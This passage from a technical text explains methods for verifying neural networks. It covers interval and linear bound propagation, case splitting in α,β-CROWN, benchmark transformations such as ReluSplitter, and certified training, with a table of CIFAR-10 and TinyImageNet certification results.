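IC3 also offers little advantage on a feed-forward network, because its strength is in handling long runs, and such a network has none. A recurrent quantized network does have long runs, and one can translate it into a circuit for a hardware model checker. But a single IC3 proof may need thousands of solver queries, each about a full pass through the network. On the 6-bit digit classifier, such queries took a median of 5 seconds after all the simplifications, and the solver failed to answer many queries about larger perturbations.

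Neural-network verifiers exploit a different kind of structure. For small changes to an image, many neurons are stable, meaning their sums stay positive or stay negative for all allowed inputs. A stable ReLU is a linear function, so it needs no case distinction. The gains from dropping cases in the 2021 experiment also came from this stability.

One can remove this structure without changing what a network computes. Suppose a neuron's sum z always lies between 0 and 2, so that relu(z) = z. Because

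$$z = 1+\mathrm{relu}(z-1)-\mathrm{relu}(1-z),$$

two unstable neurons can replace the stable one. A VNN-COMP benchmark called ReluSplitter uses transformations of this kind to make easy instances harder. The two leading tools solved all 120 of its instances, which include some unaltered networks, while PyRAT, third overall, solved 94. The same function can thus be easy or hard to verify depending on its weights.

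### Interval bounds

Sound but incomplete methods avoid the exponential worst case by sometimes answering "unknown". The simplest one, interval propagation, starts with a range for each input and computes a range for each neuron, layer by layer. It takes about twice as long as running the network, so it runs in polynomial time.

Take Bollig's network for the larger of two numbers, with both inputs between 0 and 1. Its third neuron is then always 0, which leaves two:

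$$y=\mathrm{relu}(x_1-x_2)+\mathrm{relu}(x_2).$$

The difference x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 1, so the first neuron outputs a value between 0 and 1. So does the second, since x₂ lies between 0 and 1. The interval for y is therefore 0 to 2, but its true range is 0 to 1.

If outputs of 2.5 or more are forbidden, this proves the network safe. If outputs of 1.2 or more are forbidden, the network is still safe, but the method returns "unknown" because it treats the two neurons as independent. In fact, the first can reach 1 only when x₂ = 0 and the second only when x₂ = 1.

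Linear bounds keep track of some of this dependence. For z between −1 and 1, relu(z) is at most (z + 1)/2, so

$$y\le\frac{x_1-x_2+1}{2}+x_2=\frac{x_1+x_2+1}{2}\le 1.5.$$

This is better than 2 but still not enough. Splitting on the sign of the first neuron's sum lowers the bound to 1, because y = x₁ if x₁ ≥ x₂ and y = x₂ otherwise. α,β-CROWN combines linear bounds with this kind of splitting and runs many cases in parallel on a graphics processor. Splitting can make a verifier complete for ReLU networks, but it also brings back the exponential worst case.

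Interval analysis also works well for quantized networks. Rounding, clipping and ReLU never reverse the order of two numbers, so the analysis only needs to apply them to both ends of an interval, and the result fully accounts for the format's arithmetic. If overflowing numbers wrap around, the order can change, and the analysis has to assume that the neuron can take any value in the format.

Incomplete methods return no answer to some questions that have one. In VNN-COMP 2026, a deliberately minimal tool called SuperSimple searched for counterexamples and then computed linear bounds, without splitting. It proved 544 instances safe, compared with 1,982 for α,β-CROWN, but it also entered fewer benchmarks and ran without a graphics processor. The difference varied greatly between benchmarks. On networks that classify malware, SuperSimple proved 120 instances safe and α,β-CROWN proved 121. On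 one set of image classifiers, SuperSimple proved none and α,β-CROWN proved 127, because the benchmark's designers had left out the instances that simple linear bounds can prove.

### Training for certification

A network's weights affect how tight its bounds are, so one can train it to have tight bounds. Ordinary training adjusts the weights to reduce the network's error on the training examples. Interval-bound training also computes intervals for the output scores over all allowed perturbations and penalizes the worst combination of scores within them. Mathias Lechner and colleagues adapted this method to quantized networks in 2022.

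For VNN-COMP 2026, Konstantin Kaulen trained six image classifiers with a recent version of the method and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet are standard sets of small colour photographs, with 10 and 200 classes respectively. The perturbation is the largest change allowed to each pixel, as a fraction of the full brightness range.

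| Images and perturbation | Network | Correct | Certified | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | standard | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

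Training for perturbations lowers accuracy. Ordinary networks classify more than 95 percent of CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with about 84 percent for the standard network trained for perturbations of 2/255 and 57 percent for the one trained for 8/255. But the networks trained for the larger perturbation are easier to verify, and verification times out on little more than one percent of images.

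Even so, verification is a bottleneck. The 2,994 timeouts account for nearly 35 days of computing, and they make it hard to compare networks. For perturbations of 2/255, the wide CIFAR-10 network has a lower certified accuracy than the standard one. But if every image that timed out is robust, 74.6 percent of the wide network's answers are robust, compared with 72.6 percent of the standard network's. The wide network may therefore be more robust, but the verifier could not establish this in the time allowed.

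The training also targets one property, chosen in advance. For example, a network trained to withstand small changes in brightness may not be easy to certify against rotations. The training helps with a network already in use only if the owner is willing to retrain it and accept the loss of accuracy.
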